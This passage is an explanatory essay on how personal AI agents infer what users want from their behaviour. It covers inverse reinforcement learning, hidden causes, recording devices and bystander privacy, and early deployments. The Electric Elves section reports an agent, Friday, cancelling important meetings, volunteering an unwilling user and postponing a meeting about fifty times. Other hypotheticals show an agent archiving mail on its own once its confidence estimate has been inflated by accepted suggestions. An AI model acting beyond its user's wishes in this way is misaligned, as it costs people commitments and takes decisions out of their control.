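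Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the general method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and tries to work out the reward function.

The main difficulty is identifiability, which is whether even unlimited data of the same kind could single out one correct explanation. A reward function that gives every action zero fits anything a person does, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the person's preferences the same. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, provided that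 the person's choices follow a known pattern of mostly choosing what is best. In the bank example, the agent would need to see what the user does in April and with other companies' promotions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified an ambiguity that such observations don't remove. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner. The reward function represents what she wants, and the planner turns it into actions, with all her biases and mistakes. The agent can observe only the actions. They assume that it can already predict every one of these perfectly, so it has nothing more to learn by watching. Even then, at least three explanations fit a user who archives her bank's offers:

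| Explanation | Reward for archiving | Reward for leaving | How she chooses | What she would want from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | Archive the offers |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward | Leave them in the inbox |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Archives whatever the rewards are | She doesn't mind |

The same three explanations can fit any behaviour, so an agent that predicts its user perfectly could still be wrong about whether she wants help with what she does or protection from it.

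Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three explanations in the table each add only a few lines of code to such a description, so they are about as short as possible. A realistic explanation would also have to specify how strongly each bias affects her, so it is probably longer. Whatever the true explanation is, reversing both the reward function and the planner gives another that fits equally well and is hardly any longer. Preferring simple explanations therefore doesn't stop an agent from concluding that she wants the opposite of what she really wants.

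The last step is easy to prove, as long as the programming language is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic explanation is longer, and support this with indirect evidence, such as centuries of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality.

In practice, no designer would take the anti-rational user seriously. People recognise one another's intentions all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they pursue it. These assumptions can't come from observed behaviour alone, so an agent has to get them from somewhere else. They add that a few modest assumptions may be enough.

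### What assumptions and questions can add

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because it takes longer than that. An agent that attributed the missed deadline to a preference for immediate pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

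Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone doesn't exclude the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the person is fairly good at getting what they want, or that the agent already has the correct reward function for some of the tasks. They tested both options on simulated people with known biases who moved around a grid. Learning a person's biases from data could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network that learned to imitate the person's planning was imprecise, and the harm from this outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. They concluded that agents will need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data. The assumptions avoid the impossibility result in principle, but the 2019 methods could not make good use of them.

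An agent's model of a person is never exactly right, so it matters how far a small error in the model can mislead the agent. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that in the worst case, a tiny error in the model can lead to an enormous error about what the person wants. That case is contrived, because the person has to depart from the model in exactly the situations that the agent has recorded. They also proved that, under a further condition, the average error about what the person wants is at most proportional to the error in the model, so better models lower that limit. The condition is, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less likely to prefer it.

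However, their proofs assume that the data would identify a single reward function if the model were right, so a better model of human biases would not by itself help to choose among the three rules for the bank's messages. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that completely eliminating both ambiguity and mistaken models will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow areas. Managing a whole inbox is too broad to be one of these areas, though sorting advertisements may be narrow enough.

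*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that observation alone can't always reveal what a user wants. Suppose two users have identical records, but one wants fraud warnings in her inbox, while the other gets them by phone and wants the emails archived. An agent with only the record must treat both users alike. If it archives a warning with probability *x*, it is wrong for the first user with probability *x* and for the second with probability 1 − *x*, so it is wrong at least half the time for at least one of them. More observation of the same kind doesn't change this, but one reliable statement from each user would.

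An agent also needs a way to choose its questions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, had a robot look for features that varied widely between demonstrations, which suggests that the person wasn't paying attention to them. The robot then said what it was unsure about and asked for demonstrations that would settle it. This worked significantly better than random questions or more passive observation. The method might not transfer well to the bank example, because the sender, the type of message and the month never varied. That consistency reflects only what the bank happened to send, but a robot might reasonably take it as a sign of what its teacher cares about.

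Words can be ambiguous too, and *Masked IRL* (2025) uses demonstrations to help interpret them. If the user says "archive the bank's rubbish", the agent can look at the six card offers she archived to see what she means by "rubbish". Her instruction also makes it less likely that she was archiving everything that month.

### Habits people want and habits they regret

Suppose the agent correctly infers the rule "archive this sender" from a user who archives every email from her bank. She may do this because she checks her account in the bank's app, or because she is in debt and avoids anything to do with money, although she wishes she didn't. An agent that takes over the archiving saves her a chore in the first case, but in the second it makes it easier for her to ignore a problem that is getting worse.

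In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host kindly refills it, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would have been fine. They model the guest's conflict by giving each person an impulsive self, which responds to whatever is in front of it, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead.

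One application of the model is to a person looking through posts on social media. The reflective self benefits from the posts until it has had enough. But whenever a post appeals to the impulsive self, the person automatically moves on to the next one. If *p* is the share of posts that appeal to the impulsive self, the person looks at an average of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) more posts after the reflective self has had enough.

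Suppose the reflective self wants to stop after an average of 10 posts and values each of those at 1.5. Each post takes time that would have been worth 1 elsewhere. If half the posts appeal to the impulsive self, the person looks at 11 posts and gains 15 − 11, or 4. If 90 per cent do, the person looks at 19 posts and loses 4. An agent that judged by behaviour alone would see engagement rise by more than 70 per cent and conclude that its choice of posts had improved. In the model, someone who foresees the loss stops visiting, so engagement can rise steadily and then suddenly fall to zero.

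Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so the harm in their model doesn't come from a commercial motive. They also treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. This seems right for someone avoiding her debts, but less so for someone whose plans never leave time for anything enjoyable. An agent can't tell from a record of what a person did which self it should help.

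Some behaviour does give clues to a user's intention. People who block a website during working hours are trying to restrain themselves, as are people who buy small bags of crisps, like the owner of the imaginary smart pantry. An agent could also ask the user to approve a general rule at a quiet moment. Users will think more carefully about "Should I keep archiving everything from your bank?" than about a button beside each message.

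### Suggestions that confirm themselves

Once an agent starts making suggestions, its record no longer shows only what the user would have done alone. Cypher wanted Eager never to interrupt people with questions, so the program treated any action that matched its highlighting as confirmation and any other action as rejection. But a user may choose an item partly because it is highlighted.

Suppose an agent has seen its user archive all *k* messages from the bank. It estimates the chance that she will archive the next one as (*k* + 1) ÷ (*k* + 2), and it may act without asking if this estimate is above 0.95. After six messages the estimate is 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875, so the agent only makes suggestions. She is busy and accepts the next 13 suggestions without reading the messages. The estimate is now 20 ÷ 21, or about 0.952, and the agent begins to archive the bank's mail by itself, although she made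 only six of those 19 decisions unprompted. If the agent then counts every message she doesn't retrieve as another success, its estimate will keep rising, even though she may not know that the messages exist.

An accepted suggestion is still evidence of what the user wants, but it can be much weaker evidence than an unprompted action. Suppose a user who wants the bank's mail archived always archives it, with or without a suggestion, while a user who doesn't care archives half of it unprompted and accepts 90 per cent of suggestions to archive it. The first user is then 1,024 times as likely as the second to archive ten messages in a row unprompted, but only about 2.9 times as likely to accept ten suggestions in a row.

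The agent should therefore record which actions followed its suggestions and give those actions less weight. It could also occasionally withhold a suggestion to see what the user does without it. This would not undo changes the suggestions had already caused in the user's habits, such as one Coco trial participant's new study habit.

### Tests with vague requests

Recent tests of language-model agents separate the ability to operate a phone from the ability to work out what its owner wants. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on a simulated Android phone with 23 apps. For the personalised tasks, an agent might be told only to order lunch. It could read a log of the user's past actions, but not the profile that listed the user's preferences. It could also question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, which had the profile.

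In tests that Chen and colleagues published in April 2026, models that did well with explicit instructions performed about 30 per cent worse on average when success depended on the user's preferences or on deciding whether to act at all. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell below 50 per cent on such tasks. In the personalised tasks, 93.8 per cent of its failures came from poor clarification or from satisfying only some of the user's preferences. Better models have appeared since then, but the failures are still informative because the simulated user could have supplied what was missing from the log. The agents often did not ask the right questions or did not make good use of the answers.

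*PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied real records of two months of Android use by 91 people. Most people made one-off requests more often than any other kind. In the records set aside for testing, the researchers identified 775 actions that reflected a preference and 215 that were routine, an average of between two and three routine actions per person. Some people had no clear routines. Most of the agents tested could not make reliable suggestions without an instruction. A memory system that stored preferences separately from routines improved suggestions by 7.3 per cent and performance on vague instructions by 15.7 per cent.

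Lyu and colleagues had annotators decide which actions counted as preferences or routines by comparing each one with the person's earlier behaviour. An agent can therefore do well on this test by continuing an established pattern, whether or not the person is happy with it. About a third of the preference examples involved entertainment, such as watching videos. If one of the 91 people was trying to watch less, an agent would still score well for opening the usual app.

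## What does an agent miss when life happens off-line?

An agent can misread even a complete record of what its user did, and most records are far from complete. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that an agent can learn a decision only if it can observe the attributes behind it, and CAP, their own agent, had no record of which rooms were free. Suppose a user always books room A if it is free and room B if it isn't, and room A is free 60 per cent of the time. Her choices would look random in CAP's records, and CAP could do no better than always predict room A, which would be right 60 per cent of the time. It would predict better if it had access to the room-booking system, but not if it only had another year of her meetings to learn from.

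Off-line behaviour is anything relevant that the agent has no record of, such as a phone call, a conversation in a corridor or work on another device. Agents that read email or the whole screen still miss a great deal. In the email study of GUM by Shaikh and colleagues, one participant said the emails in the account were "not representative of my life". Many of GUM's errors came from relying on unrepresentative emails, which led it to give too much weight to someone's finances, a hobby or a recent purchase. All five people who later let Gumbo record their computer screens said it would miss events elsewhere, and one wished it could capture their phone activity.

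LongNAP learned only from phone screens. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of someone who snoozes an alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02. A model might well predict another snooze, and it could be right whether the person is ill, slept badly or has the day off. But an assistant needs the reason to decide whether to move the nine o'clock meeting.

### An agreement in the corridor

Suppose a user accepts a colleague's invitation if the two have already agreed in person to meet, and otherwise declines it. They have agreed beforehand for 80 of every 100 invitations. Her agent receives the invitations but has no record of the conversations, and nothing in an invitation shows whether one took place. The agent can do no better than accept every invitation, which is right 80 per cent of the time but commits her to the 20 meetings she would have declined.

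Copying her acceptance rate would be worse. If the agent accepted 80 per cent of the invitations at random, it would correctly accept 64 and correctly decline 4, so it would be right only 68 per cent of the time.

Now suppose her colleagues find out that the agent accepts invitations automatically. They no longer need to ask her first, so the share agreed in person falls to 50 per cent, and so does the agent's accuracy. If an unwanted meeting does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the agent's average benefit per invitation drops from 0.6 to zero by Horvitz's calculation. The agent would log 100 acceptances both before and after the change, so unless she cancels meetings or complains, the agent has no sign of a problem.

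### Causes, actions and outcomes

In the corridor example, the agent misses the cause of a decision. It can also miss what the user did or how things turned out, and it learns a different wrong lesson from each gap.

| Gap | What happened | What the record shows | Wrong lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen cause | She declined because the two hadn't agreed to meet | Similar invitations, some accepted and some declined | She decides at random |
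| Unseen action | She answered a client's message by phone | A message with no reply | The client's messages can wait |
| Unseen outcome | She went to a meeting and it went badly | An accepted invitation | She would like more meetings of this kind |

When an agent cannot observe the cause of a user's decision, it may learn a pattern that only coincides with that cause. If the user and her colleague usually talk over lunch on Tuesdays, most of the invitations they have agreed on will arrive on Tuesday afternoons. The agent may conclude that she favours invitations sent on Tuesdays, and its predictions will become less accurate if the lunch moves to Thursday.

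Actions missing from its record can mislead an agent badly, because people often use the phone for whatever is most urgent. Suppose a client sends a user ten urgent messages and ten routine ones. She answers all ten urgent ones, eight by phone and two by email, and answers six of the routine ones by email. An agent that observes only her email will record a reply rate of 20 per cent for urgent messages and 60 per cent for routine ones. If it ranks her inbox by reply rate, it will put the urgent messages below the routine ones.

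Recording the screen doesn't necessarily help. NAPsack, a tool that Shaikh and colleagues released for recording computer use, keeps screenshots only from around the time of a click, scroll or keystroke, which saves about three-quarters of the storage. If the user spends half an hour on the phone discussing the document in front of her, NAPsack's record will look much the same as if she had gone to lunch.

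Unseen outcomes don't lower the agent's accuracy in predicting what a user will do. It may correctly predict every week that she will accept her manager's meeting invitation, although the meetings achieve nothing and she keeps attending because she has to.

An agent that gets one piece of missing information about an off-line event may still lack others. A call log would show that the user phoned a client, but not why she chose to phone or whether the client was satisfied.

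### When copying still works

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when a program can match a demonstrator who has information the program lacks. In their example, drones film highway traffic. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind also responds to.

They reduce this to a model in which the visible traffic, the light and the driver's action each have two possible values. The driver should accelerate when the traffic and the light match, and hold back when they don't. Matches occur half the time, whatever the traffic looks like. The driver can see the light, so he or she always acts correctly and scores 1. The footage doesn't show the light, so the driver seems to accelerate at random, about half the time. A program that copies this behavior perfectly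 will choose wrongly as often as rightly, and will score 0.5 however much footage it learns from.

Zhang and colleagues then proved a general condition. Suppose a program has the demonstrations and a correct diagram of what influences what, but no record of how well each action turned out. For the diagram to guarantee that the program can match the demonstrator, some of the details the program can observe must account for every link between action and outcome other than the action's own effect. Roughly, once the program has taken those details into account, nothing hidden may affect both what the demonstrator does and how well it turns out.

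A hidden cause is therefore harmless if it affects only the user's choice. If she books whichever of two identical rooms she walked past that morning, an agent can't predict which one she will pick, but either will suit her. CAP doesn't know which rooms are free, which is more serious because room availability affects both her choice and whether the meeting can go ahead. The corridor agreement isn't harmless either, because it determines both whether she accepts the meeting and whether she wants it.

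Even when the diagram does not guarantee that a program can match the demonstrator, the recorded figures sometimes make it possible. This can work if the program observes a later event through which the action has all its influence on the outcome. The program then chooses actions that make the event as common as it was under the demonstrator. For meetings, such an event would have to capture everything that makes a meeting worthwhile, and it is hard to think of one that does.

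Extra information can make copying worse here too, as it did in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. In another version of the highway example, the program could observe whether a car to the left was braking. That braking depended partly on the tail light and partly on the weather, which also affected how well the drive went. Neither the tail light nor the weather was in the record. A program that ignored the car to the left reproduced the driver's results almost exactly, differing by 0.0018, where zero is a perfect match. A program that used everything it could observe differed by 0.29. Designers therefore can't assume that every sensor they add to an agent will help.

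*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extended the condition to tasks with several decisions in a row. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applied the approach to simulated robots on much longer tasks. In one task, an ant-like robot crosses a maze in a wind that the copying program can't detect but that disturbs the program's compass. A rule such as "turn right when the compass points east" may fit the demonstrations but steer the robot into a wall when the wind changes.

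Programs that used all the available readings almost never succeeded. Two new methods that left out the misleading ones averaged 90 per cent of the expert's success rate. These methods relied on a diagram of what influenced what in the simulation, and nobody has a comparable diagram of a person's working life. The programs could also practise in the maze, whereas an agent can't send trial acceptances to its user's colleagues.

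An agent may still find evidence of a hidden cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes hidden causes that the demonstrator can observe from those the demonstrator can't, and shows that a program can infer something about the first kind from the history of earlier events. For example, a colleague who has just spoken to the user may send her a message that mentions the conversation. Suppose such a message comes before 72 of the 80 invitations they have agreed on and 2 of the other 20. An agent that accepts only invitations with a message would raise its accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent. It would accept only 2 unwanted meetings, but it would decline 8 that she wanted. If colleagues work out what the agent looks for, some will start mentioning conversations that settled nothing to get their invitations accepted.

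### Mistaking its own actions for evidence

An agent can also go wrong by treating its own choices as if its user had made them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A program that watches the expert without knowing this learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the program chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and still predicts the prize with certainty, although its real chance is 50 per cent.

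The agent can make the same mistake with the invitations. The user accepts one only if she has already agreed to the meeting in person, so her acceptance proves that she agreed. When the agent accepts one, the chance that she has agreed is still only 80 per cent. An agent that ignores this difference may treat its own acceptance as proof too and buy a non-refundable train ticket for the meeting, which would be wasted one time in five.

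Ortega and colleagues propose that a program should treat its own action as an intervention, something it imposed on the situation from outside. The program then infers nothing from the action about facts that were settled beforehand, such as where the prize is. It can learn about those facts only from what happens after it acts.

One illustration uses five slot machines, the best of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert chooses the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Two programs imitated the expert for 20 rounds without being told which machine was best. The program that treated its own choices as evidence of which machine was best tended to repeat them, and it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. The program that learned only from the payouts favoured the best machine by the end of all three runs.

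More recordings of the expert would not solve this problem, even if they included every possible sequence of events, because the expert made every recorded choice with information the program lacks. An expert could instead correct the program as it acts during training, much as in DAgger. If no expert is available, the program needs some assumptions about what the hidden facts might be. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem may be negligible when the program's observations reveal most of the information the expert used. This would be true if, for example, an invitation reliably stated whether the two had agreed.

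A personal agent may also be unable to learn from outcomes. If a meeting goes badly and nobody writes this down, the agent has no result to learn from.

### Phones, microphones and glasses

Designers can try to close these gaps by recording more of the user's life. A phone could show that she called the client, and a microphone could pick up the agreement in the corridor.

*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much different kinds of information help a model infer what someone wants from a digital assistant, such as finding out whether an item can go in the recycling. For the study, 348 people acted out everyday scenes while wearing Meta's camera glasses, producing 3,477 short recordings. Besides the video, the model could use a transcript of any speech, invented phone content such as calendars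 and messages, and descriptions of the wearer's earlier recordings.

Each of these additions helped in the scenes where it was relevant, by as much as 30 per cent when the model had to describe the goal in its own words. Speech helped more than phone content or history, probably because those two contained so much irrelevant material. The best model, GPT-4.1, produced relevant goals only 55 per cent of the time, though newer models may do better. When choosing among four similar goals, people were right 93 per cent of the time and the best model 84 per cent.

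These results probably overstate how much a wearable device would reveal in ordinary life, because the researchers wrote the scenes to contain the clues a model would need. About two-thirds of the goals were searches, many about something the wearer was looking at. In ordinary life, a user may accept a meeting because of a conversation she had last month, before she bought the glasses.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built ProAgent, an assistant for glasses and a phone that offers help during the day, such as bus times when the wearer approaches a stop. Continuous video would use too much power, so ProAgent keeps lower-power sensors running and uses the camera more often only when that seems worthwhile. It predicted when people needed help up to 27.7 per cent more accurately than earlier systems. In a study with 20 participants, 85 per cent were satisfied and willing to use it in daily life.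 Taking pictures less often did little harm while the wearer was still, but could miss important events when the wearer was moving. Even someone who wears the glasses all day will therefore do some things that ProAgent doesn't record.

Sensors can also add false information. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) describes an assistant that listens to conversations on behalf of one user. Its developers tested it on recordings of research meetings in which participants had also read out strings of digits as a separate exercise. The software mistook some of the digits for dates and added them to the user's profile, until the developers noticed and excluded number words.

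In the corridor example, suppose a microphone picks up 60 of the 80 agreements and never records a false one. The agent can safely accept those 60 invitations. Of the other 40, half have an agreement behind them and half don't. If the agent declines all 40, it is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as without the microphone, but its errors are now meetings she wanted and missed. The microphone is more useful if the agent leaves those 40 to the user. She then has 40 invitations to answer instead of 100, and the agent accepts no unwanted meetings. But the microphone also records everything else she and her colleagues talk about in the corridor.

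### What recording costs the user and everyone else

Users may find this exchange acceptable at first and then stop thinking about it. Two of the five participants in the Gumbo trial sometimes forgot that it was processing what they did. Participants also began to offer it more data once they found its suggestions useful, despite their earlier worries about privacy. Shaikh and colleagues point out that this can reinforce itself, since more data improves the suggestions, which encourages people to share more. A leak then does more damage. *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (2026) warns that long recordings of daily life cover health, money and relationships in enough detail to build a profile of the person.

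In a survey of 50 people for *REMORA* (2026), a voice-based memory assistant, 64 per cent answered "yes" or "maybe" to an assistant that would listen with consent, while 92 per cent were at least slightly concerned about privacy. The paper concludes that people object less to being recorded than to losing control of the record. That may be true of the assistant's owner, but a colleague it records in the corridor has no control over the record.

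According to *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, the other people in a conversation haven't consented to the assistant and can't inspect the profile it keeps, and its false alarms interrupt them too. *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* notes that an always-on microphone inevitably records them, which raises problems under European data protection law and various wiretapping laws. It recommends visible signs of recording and ways for bystanders to opt out. Processing the audio on the device would keep it off a company's servers, but the wearer would still have a record of what other people said.

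In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 bystanders in China. They asked about six situations, including a street, a gym and a meeting room. Bystanders wanted more control over the sharing of recordings than wearers were willing to give, and were more in favour of wearers asking first. The two groups differed most over recording among strangers in a gym. Only 41 per cent of bystanders and 35 per cent of wearers thought the small recording light on such glasses was enough.

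Stronger protections also have drawbacks. Wang and colleagues asked ten researchers or designers and ten experienced users to assess twelve of them. A clearer signal disrupts the conversation. A gesture or badge that means "don't record me" makes bystanders responsible for protecting themselves, and automatic blurring takes some control from the wearer. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that one set of consent tools deals mainly with the wearer's choices, and that negotiating with bystanders remains a separate problem.

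Depending on the situation, between 65 and 90 per cent of bystanders in Wang and colleagues' survey said they would do something about being recorded. In the meeting room, 35 per cent said they would accept it, compared with 10 to 15 per cent elsewhere. The researchers suggest that pressures at work may discourage people from objecting. An agent that records office conversations could therefore meet little open resistance from colleagues who dislike it.

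The most common response was to avoid the camera, as between 52 and 80 per cent of bystanders said they would. They were responding to imagined situations and may behave differently in real ones. But if colleagues avoid a microphone in the same way, the agent will miss some of the conversations it was meant to capture. If half of the 60 recorded agreements were instead made out of the microphone's range, the user would have to answer 70 of every 100 invitations herself.

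## What has happened when such agents were put to everyday use?

Around 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California gave themselves agents that could postpone or cancel meetings, order lunch and volunteer people for presentations. They named the project Electric Elves and each person's agent Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how the first version learned and what went wrong when it ran 24 hours a day.

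Friday used the same kind of decision trees as CAP. Whenever it had a decision to make, it recorded about a dozen details of the situation and asked the user what she wanted. It also asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It built one tree from the first set of answers to predict the right action, and another from the second set to predict whether to act or ask. These explicit answers should have been clearer evidence than CAP got from watching people fill in a calendar.

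Early tests went well, but users didn't always answer Friday's questions. Friday would then wait indefinitely while everyone else sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. This improved matters, but there were still some dramatic failures:

| What Friday did | Cause |
|---|---|
| Cancelled a meeting with the division director | It generalised too far from its examples |
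| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | The time limit forced a decision, and Friday chose wrongly |
| Volunteered a user for a presentation he didn't want to give | Both of the above |
| Postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | It applied a learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to other people |

Only the first failure was caused by learning alone. In the second and third, Friday correctly asked the user first but got no reply in time. In the fourth, each delay was reasonable on its own, but they added up to about four hours. Gumbo's designers had the same problem when they weighed each interruption separately.

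The researchers solved this by having Friday plan several steps ahead, including what to do if nobody answered. Suppose, with invented figures, that Friday estimates an 80 per cent chance that its user will miss a meeting, and that wrongly cancelling it carries a penalty of 20. Cancelling immediately has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 20, or 4. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes carries a penalty of 3, but gives the user a 90 per cent chance of replying. If she doesn't reply, Friday cancels after all, so the expected penalty of this plan is 3 + 0.1 × 4, or 3.4. This is lower than 4, so Friday should postpone even though its estimate is already fairly high.

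The new version ran for several months and made many thousands of decisions about when to act and when to ask. Scerri and colleagues judged these decisions consistently sensible, though they were assessing their own system in their own research group. Some users still wanted to rule out particular actions, so the researchers added fixed limits that Friday could not override.

### PTIME and the CALO tests

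PTIME, the calendar agent that SRI International built for the CALO project in the 2000s, left more of the decision to its user. She might type "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim", and PTIME would work out possible schedules, moving existing meetings if necessary, and usually show her about ten. When she picked one, PTIME updated its model of her preferences, treating her choice as evidence that she liked that schedule better than the others.

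If PTIME had wrongly stopped offering a user mornings, she could not have corrected the mistake by choosing one, just as Coco's users can't accept an offer it never makes. PTIME reduced this risk by including some schedules that differed from those it ranked highest.

An annual test measured how much CALO's agents had learned. People used the system for a week, and then an independent evaluator put the same questions to two copies of it, one that kept what it had learned and one with that learning removed. A typical question was how to rank five possible meeting times, and the evaluator scored each answer from 0 to 4.

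The scoring made the copy without learning look better than it was. A ranking unrelated to the correct one still earned 2 points out of 4. Some questions had only two possible answers and came in three versions, so a program that always gave the first answer would have an even chance of getting at least two right. Two correct answers gave a score of 67 per cent, above the target for the copy that had learned.

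The participants came from the organisation that was building the software, and they worked in a special room with guidance on how many meetings to arrange. The test could therefore show that PTIME had learned something about them, but not whether anyone would choose to use it at their own desk. Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*, acknowledges that the evaluation focused almost entirely on the technology and too little on whether it was useful and easy to use.

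Many people were also reluctant to give PTIME control of their schedules, and it sometimes responded slowly because other parts of CALO used so much memory. Yorke-Smith concludes that a trial in everyday use depends on how easily people can adopt the system. This is difficult because a learning agent needs regular use to become helpful, but people won't use it regularly until it is. Anyone who went back to an ordinary calendar also stopped giving PTIME examples to learn from.

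CALO led to several companies, including the one that made Siri. People could find a voice assistant useful even if it learned nothing about them, so Siri's success is not evidence that PTIME's learning worked.

### Gmail Priority Inbox

Google could avoid PTIME's vicious circle because millions of people already read their mail in Gmail. Priority Inbox, announced in August 2010 (Aberdeen, 2010), put the messages it classified as important in a separate section of the inbox, but did not answer, file or delete anything.

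*The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, describes a program that predicts how likely a user is to act on a message within a set period, for example by opening it or replying. It uses hundreds of features, such as how much of the sender's mail she reads and whether she started the conversation. If she takes no action, the program counts the message as unimportant only if she has had an opportunity to see it, so mail isn't counted as unimportant just because she was on holiday.

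The program combines two models. One learns from everybody's mail, and the other stores only how a particular user differs from the shared model. Each gives the message a score, and the program adds the scores to get *s*, which it converts to a probability:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*))

Suppose the shared model gives a running club's newsletter a score of −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 38 per cent. One user always reads it, so her personal model adds 1.5. This raises the total to 1 and the probability to 73 per cent. A new user's personal model adds nothing, so she gets the shared prediction. This largely solves the cold start problem, but it requires one company to learn from everyone's mail.

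Priority Inbox also needs a threshold, the score above which it marks a message as important. Google found that users wanted very different amounts of mail in the important section, and that it couldn't infer this preference from their other behaviour. Users had to show it by marking messages as important or unimportant themselves. If a user's corrections consistently went in one direction, the program adjusted her threshold immediately.

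Priority Inbox was about 80 per cent accurate, give or take five points, at predicting whether people would act on a message. It missed important messages at three to four times the rate at which it promoted unimportant ones. However, many of the apparent misses were messages that users had opened even though they agreed that they were unimportant. People read things for all sorts of reasons, which was also a problem for Letizia and other reading agents. Accuracy was two or three points higher for active users of Priority Inbox, because the program's choices influenced which messages they opened.

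A second test used 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand:

| What the program used | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Shared model only | 45% |
| Shared and personal models | 38% |
| Both models and a personal threshold | 31% |

These error rates are high partly because people mostly mark messages that the program got wrong. The personal threshold reduced errors by seven percentage points, as much as the personal model did, although it relied on what users told the program rather than on what the program observed. The test may exaggerate the threshold's benefit, since the program also used such marks to set it.

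Aberdeen and colleagues then measured whether Priority Inbox saved time. Among Google employees who received similar amounts of mail, the roughly 2,000 who used it spent 6 per cent less time reading mail overall and 13 per cent less time reading unimportant mail. Someone who reads mail for an hour a day would save less than four minutes. They don't mention assigning employees at random, so users may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their reading time.

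Users also became more confident about archiving or deleting messages in bulk. This probably accounts for some of the time saved, but it makes the program's mistakes more serious. An important message in the wrong section is harder to notice, and a user who deletes the whole section deletes that message too.

### The assistants of 2025 and 2026

Recent consumer assistants can access much more than Priority Inbox could. In December 2025, Google introduced CC, an experimental agent that connects to a person's Gmail, Calendar and Drive and sends a briefing every morning (Google, 2025). According to Google Labs' *CC*, it may also draft emails unasked, but it adds events to the calendar only when the user asks. Users teach CC their preferences by emailing it.

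CC can still infer things about a user from their account. In Android Central's *I tried Google's CC productivity agent in Workspace*, the reviewer says CC's welcome message mentioned his career in journalism. CC then reminded him of a meeting he had arranged weeks earlier, which he found very helpful. This is one person's impression after a few days, and CC only had to look up a date to give the reminder, not learn a habit.

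The briefing moved into the Gemini app in May 2026 as Daily Brief, according to TecnoAndroid's *Google CC diventa agente AI per famiglie con account dedicato*. In September, *The new CC, an AI agent built for families* (Shane, 2026) announced a different CC for households. This CC has its own Google account. It receives only the messages and files that family members share with it, according to Engadget's *Google's revamped CC is an AI agent for families and groups*, and can't search their inboxes. Users can have mail from certain senders, such as a child's school, forwarded automatically. The new CC therefore observes less than the old one, and more of its information comes from what users choose to share.

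Gemini's Personal Intelligence, which Google released in January 2026, can draw on a person's email, photos, YouTube history and searches. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), a Google executive describes using it to buy tyres. Gemini retrieved his van's number plate from a photograph and suggested all-weather tyres, partly because other photographs showed family road trips. He could check the number plate by looking at the van, but the suggestion depended on an inference about how the family uses the van, which is harder to check and easier to get wrong.

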